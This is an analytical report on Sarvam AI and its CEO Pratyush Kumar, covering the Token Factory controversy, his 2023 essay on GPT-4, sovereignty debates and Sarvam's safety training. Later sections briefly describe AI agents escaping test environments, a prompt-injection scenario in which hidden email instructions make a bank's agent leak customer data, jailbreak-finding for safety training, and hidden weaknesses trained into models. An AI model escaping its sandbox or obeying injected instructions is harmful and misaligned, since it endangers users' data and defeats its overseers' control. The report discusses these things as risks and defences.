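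Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists Sarvam-105B and Google's Gemma 4 in Sarvam's catalogue, along with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A customer picks a model and sends a prompt, which Sarvam's system processes to generate the answer. The system also stores parts of earlier prompts so that it doesn't have to process them again.

Sarvam said it was already handling more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. How much revenue that volume would produce depends on the kind of token. For its own 105B model, Sarvam charges Rs 10 per million input tokens, or Rs 0.25 if the text is already in storage. At those prices, 450 billion input tokens a day would bring in Rs 4.5 million if they were all new and about Rs 110,000 if they were all stored.

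The launch caused an online backlash, which Bloomberg covered in *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (Business Standard, 2026). Sarvam had been the best-known symbol of India's AI independence and had trained its models with public support, but it was now selling access to Chinese models. The timing was also bad, because Raghavan had warned that same week about India becoming a digital colony.

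Kumar replied that Sarvam hadn't changed its aims and would keep building models for India. He said building them is expensive and selling tokens helps pay for it. He and Raghavan also said private investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory. Kumar said the subsidised allocation had ended in March 2026, eight months before the launch. He added that the subsidies had gone to the cloud providers, not to Sarvam, as Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026) reported.

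If the dates and the funding are as Kumar described them, Sarvam didn't run Chinese models on subsidised chips. His point about the cloud providers is weaker. The government paid them so that Sarvam could train cheaply, so Sarvam benefited even though the money went to the providers. It also had more of its investors' money left for other things.

Raghavan argued instead that Token Factory keeps Indian users' data in India. This is a good answer to one worry about Chinese AI, because a model that runs on Sarvam's servers doesn't send prompts back to its developer. But hosting Chinese models doesn't make India any better at building its own. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, Sarvam could keep running the old versions but would get no new ones.

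On 25 November the IT ministry took Sarvam's side. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, saw no contradiction between the company's subsidised research and its commercial services. The government had supported the development of Indian models and denied that Sarvam had misused that support, according to *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. However, Krishnan relied on information from the company rather than an audit. The ministry also had an interest in the matter, because it had chosen Sarvam and the government might soon own part of the company.

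In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the questions about Sarvam legitimate but argue that its choices follow from a gap in government policy. They write that India picks a few companies to support without creating the wider industry those companies need. The small size of the Indian market is some evidence for this. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, told Business Today that Indian companies spend at most a few hundred million dollars on AI. He is an investor in Sarvam and expects the market to grow enormously, so he has little reason to understate it. With so few customers at home, it isn't surprising that Sarvam sells whichever models they want.

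### Kumar's part in it

Sarvam's models are weak evidence of Kumar's own technical ability. The company credits the February models to its "Foundation Models Team", and NVIDIA engineers worked on making them run faster. Outsiders cannot tell which ideas were his, as with the long author lists at AI4Bharat.

The company's decisions are better evidence, because Kumar is the chief executive and leads research and strategy, so he is responsible for them even when he shares them with a co-founder and investors. Under him, Sarvam went from adapting a French model to training its own within a year, and it published the weights. He has also become more commercial, or at least more open about it. In early 2026 he explained why Sarvam put technical goals ahead of financial ones, but by November he was defending Token Factory partly on the grounds that it made money.

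## What he has said about AI's benefits, risks and national control

Three months before he co-founded Sarvam, Kumar wrote *Large Language Models Humanize Technology* (2023), an essay about what LLMs could do for people who find computers hard to use. It is much more detailed than the short quotations from his later talks. He was then at Microsoft Research and AI4Bharat, so he had no AI company of his own to promote. But Microsoft was the main investor in OpenAI, and he used OpenAI's GPT-4 for every example.

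### The 2023 essay

In May 2023, soon after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models, Kumar thought the debate about AI was lopsided. People were discussing alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values), job losses and regulation, but rarely how to spread the benefits. He wrote that mobile phones had improved education, health and finance for billions of people, and that large language models might have a bigger effect sooner.

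By "humanize" he meant making technology more accessible and responsive to people's needs. He blamed three "mechanizing bottlenecks" for preventing this. Teachers and officials have to write material in advance for people they may never meet, so the material can't cover every question or language. Useful tools such as spreadsheets require training and often English. And machine learning needs so much data and expertise that ordinary people can't build a system that suits them. Kumar illustrated each bottleneck with two invented people and printed GPT-4's answers.

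| Bottleneck | Invented person | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Ravi, a high school student | Wrote a conversation between the Hindu god Hanuman and the Marvel villain Thanos |
| Content | Jaswinder, a farmer | Answered questions in Punjabi about a government scheme described in English |
| Tools | Padma, a domestic worker | Calculated her savings in Kannada, imitating a spreadsheet |
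| Tools | Anu, who can't program | Wrote code from a Hindi request to draw a rangoli, a decorative floor pattern |
| Personalisation | Ahmed, a teenager | Recommended films after he explained what he liked and disliked |
| Personalisation | Mary, a Deaf 10-year-old | Identified a hand sign from a description in words |

In Kumar's design, Jaswinder, who farms 4 acres, phones a bot and asks in Punjabi if he qualifies for a scheme that pays farming families Rs 6,000 a year. Speech recognition turns the question into text, and the LLM answers it in Punjabi from the official English description, which mentions a limit of 2 hectares. The model therefore has to convert the units. Four acres is about 1.6 hectares, and GPT-4 told him he was eligible. Kumar noted that earlier GPT models had failed at this conversion even in English.

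This is a good illustration but a weak test. GPT-4's reply didn't show the conversion from acres to hectares. The description mentions a 2019 decision to include all landholding families, with some exclusions, so a model could have given the same answer without applying the 2-hectare limit. A farmer with 6 acres (2.4 hectares) would have been a harder case, because the limit would rule the farmer out while the 2019 decision could include them. GPT-4's reply also didn't include a question about the exclusions. Kumar reported no results for the speech recognition, which has to work before the question reaches the model.

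Two of the other examples contain mistakes that he didn't point out. Padma asks how much interest her savings of Rs 52,800 would earn by October at 8% a year. Six months' interest would be about Rs 2,112, but GPT-4's answer was Rs 1,046.76, because it used the wrong savings figure and counted only one month's interest on it. In Mary's case, GPT-4's rule was that the vertical coordinates along the ring finger should decrease. It listed them as 41, 43, 41 and 39, and treated the condition as met even though the second is higher than the first. Kumar counted its answer, that the sign was a V, as a success, but under its own rule the answer should have been no.

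Kumar admitted that the models made arithmetic errors in some of his experiments. He expected the problem to be temporary because a model can use a calculator or run code, and he was right. He also called the essay "premature as a scientific contribution" and asked for formal evaluation, especially in languages with little training data. His cases show that GPT-4 could do these things at least once, but not how often it would fail.

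He proposed that the public and officials learn what LLMs could do, and that developers turn cases like Jaswinder's into tests for new models. He also wanted tools that leave people in charge, for example by letting a teacher set limits on what a student's bot does. Finally, he wanted scientists, governments and companies to work together to improve the models and regulate "bad actors".

He gave Aadhaar as an example of such cooperation and cited a paper by Raghavan, his future co-founder, about India's digital infrastructure. He also called for open-source models and far more computing power. He accepted that a few technology companies might capture most of the value, but hoped that wide access would prevent this.

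Kumar mentions existential risk twice. He writes that some people fear the consequences of AI surpassing human intelligence and want a pause, and later that much has already been written about such risks. He doesn't argue that the danger is real or exaggerated, and he neither supports nor opposes a pause. He complains that the benefits get too little attention.

### Why India should build its own AI

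In the essay, sovereignty comes up only in a sentence about semiconductor chips, but by 2026 it was one of Kumar's main public themes. At the New Delhi summit in February, he said India should build its own technology instead of relying on global monopolies, so that AI serves as a public good, according to Zarabi's *Dr Pratyush Kumar, CEO, Sarvam AI* (2026). He wanted people to be able to use AI by voice in their own languages.

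He gave other reasons at an NDTV event, apparently in the same week. He said in NDTV's *India A Hard Benchmark For What AI Needs To Get Right* that India's size and many languages make it "a tremendously hard benchmark" for AI. He also argued that India, as a large economy and ancient civilisation, should be building the technology. That argument appeals to national pride but doesn't show that building AI would serve Indians better than buying it.

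On 9 September 2026, at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai, Kumar predicted that India would lead the world in AI adoption and scale over the next decade, at prices a billion users could afford. He said Sarvam had handled 350 million minutes of voice AI in the past year, Business Standard reported. That is substantial for a startup, but would average only about 21 seconds a year per person across a billion users.

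He also called for data centres that are not subject to the US Patriot Act, a 2001 law that expanded American surveillance powers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 is more relevant to his concern, because it lets American authorities order US companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored on a server in Mumbai. An Indian-owned data centre would give customers some protection from such orders. Two months after he said this, Sarvam launched Token Factory, which sells roughly this kind of service.

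Kumar often presents wide access and national control together, but they are different aims. His own essay shows that wide access doesn't require national control, because his six examples relied entirely on an American model. If GPT-4 could help a Punjabi farmer, the case for an Indian model needs a reason other than access, such as the risk that a foreign supplier will raise prices, collect data or withdraw its service. The risk of withdrawal became less hypothetical in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to some advanced AI, as Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) reported.

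Other people define sovereignty differently or care less about it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the February summit that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and that countries should build on American technology, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). He was promoting American exports, but he had a point about self-sufficiency, since Raghavan himself told Business Today that India will have to import chips for perhaps another five years.

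Amitabh Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy institute, thinks India can become an AI power without building the biggest models. He would rather India use AI in areas such as healthcare, education and better cities (Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*). Even Nandan Nilekani, whose donation helped fund AI4Bharat, has promoted India as the world's capital for uses of AI. This approach would be a cheaper route to wide access, but it would leave India exposed if a supplier withdrew.

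The most striking lines in this debate, the warnings about a "digital colony" and "technological colonisation", are Raghavan's. He had made the first by the end of October, according to Hindustan Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026).

Kumar probably said in Business Today's March cover story that AI should be a shared capability, "not the monopoly of a few". The article attributes the line only to "he", which could mean either founder, but Kumar is the last one named before it and he made a similar point to Zarabi. It is also unclear which founder made the article's remarks on frugality, though Kumar did talk to Zarabi about "frugal engineering".

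### "A weapon system now"

On 26 September 2026, Kumar told a media conclave that rogue players were using AI and that it "is a weapon system now", according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*. He said India needed a "defence layer" and its own capabilities, but also that it should "accelerate the pace of AI".

He mentioned misuse in 2023, but only as one risk in a list. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their testing environments in a series of incidents. Ravindran and Joshi's *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026) discussed these incidents six days before his September talk. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) covered the resulting debate over whether India needed binding oversight and independent testing.

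Someone can believe both that AI is a weapon and that India should speed up, because if attackers use AI to find weaknesses faster, defenders need it to find and fix them first. Indian cyber defence already follows the principle "Use AI to fight AI", according to GovInsider's *To beat AI-powered attacks, India's Ministry of Defence is fighting fire*. Defenders also have to give the model sensitive material, such as a payment system's code, which they may not want to send abroad. Hemant Mohapatra, one of Sarvam's investors, told Business Today that some defence systems may have to run with no internet connection at all.

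However, most of this is an argument for running models in India, which is much easier than training them there. The army could install an open-weight American or Chinese model on its own servers, much as Sarvam does for Token Factory. The army would still depend on the developer for new versions, and the developer might have trained a hidden weakness into the model.

Those are good reasons to want an Indian model, but the model also has to be capable enough to help. Sarvam-105B did very badly on the independent test of typing computer commands, a skill that matters for security work. The company plans a trillion-parameter model, partly for cybersecurity, which Business Standard lists among the jobs that small models can't do.

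Acceleration also gives attackers more targets. If a bank lets an AI agent read customers' emails and look up their accounts, an attacker could hide instructions in an email, and the agent might follow them and send out private data. This attack wasn't possible before the bank installed the agent. Ashoka University's *AI won't fix broken systems* (2026) argues that AI speeds up attacks on India's digital infrastructure, but that the underlying problem is weak design.

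How much this undermines Kumar's position depends on what he wants to accelerate. Training better models in India creates few new weaknesses, but rushing agents into banks and ministries could create many. At the NDTV event, he said that innovators need to release technology and use feedback to improve it, which suggests that he wants fast deployment too. That approach works well for a chatbot that writes clumsy Tamil, because users will notice and complain, but it is a bad way to find security holes, because the first sign of one may be a theft.

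Kumar comes closest to replying when he says that government, startups and everybody else need "to take cybersecurity seriously". That is sensible, but it doesn't tell a bank whether to delay a launch until its security is ready. Ravindran and Joshi are more specific, and want independent checks, tiered access to AI systems and mandatory reporting of incidents. In October, after self-spreading AI malware had appeared in India and abroad, they also called for more capacity to monitor and investigate such threats (*The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (2026)). India could adopt all of these measures and still train models as fast as it can afford to.

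Kumar might agree, since he also warned that things could "go the other way if not regulated". But the Free Press Journal quotes only a few sentences from him, in which he doesn't name a rule he would support or say whom it should cover. The quotations are decent evidence that he considers misuse urgent and doesn't want India to slow down, but they don't show whether he would choose speed or security if the two conflicted.

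He also has a commercial interest in the answer. A month later, Sarvam signed a five-year agreement to build AI for the armed forces, including tools for operations, training and decision support (Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026)). Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which is usually less binding than a contract.

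He may still be right, and founders often build companies around what they already believe. Jaswinder's phone bot, for example, resembles the voice products that Sarvam later sold. But he made his public case for a national defence layer after he had a company that could supply one, so it deserves more scrutiny than his older views on access.

### Loss of control and safety testing

Kumar seems to have said very little in public about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. His closest remark is from the September conclave, where he called it "crazy with models deciding amongst themselves". He may have meant groups of AI agents that coordinate without a person, but the quotation is too short to tell. A limited search found no interview where he discusses alignment or loss of control at length, which doesn't show whether he worries about the problem or dismisses it.

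Sarvam has published a short account of its safety training. It built a dataset of risky requests, some specific to India, and wrote an internal specification, inspired by those of leading AI companies, for how its models should behave. It also used an automated system to find prompts that got around the models' safeguards, then paired those prompts with safe answers and trained the models on them.

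Sarvam AI then used reinforcement learning. It says it rewarded qualities such as correct answers, working code and well-structured replies, and it mentions no reward for safe behaviour. It also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. Other developers have dropped this penalty too, and the models may still be safe. But later training can weaken earlier safety training, so testing the finished model is important.

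The benchmark tables in Sarvam's post cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and tool use, but not safety. The limited search found no safety policy or safety test results from the company, though it may have published some elsewhere.

Testing is especially important for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer can't take it back. That makes open releases awkward for Kumar, who warns about rogue players. Sarvam's current models probably add little danger, because stronger open models were already available. That would be harder to say of a much larger model built for cybersecurity, if Sarvam published its weights.

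Sarvam joined the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the February summit, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Participants agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their AI and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, told Nolan that people at the summit had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control, but that the official outcome included none of these risks.
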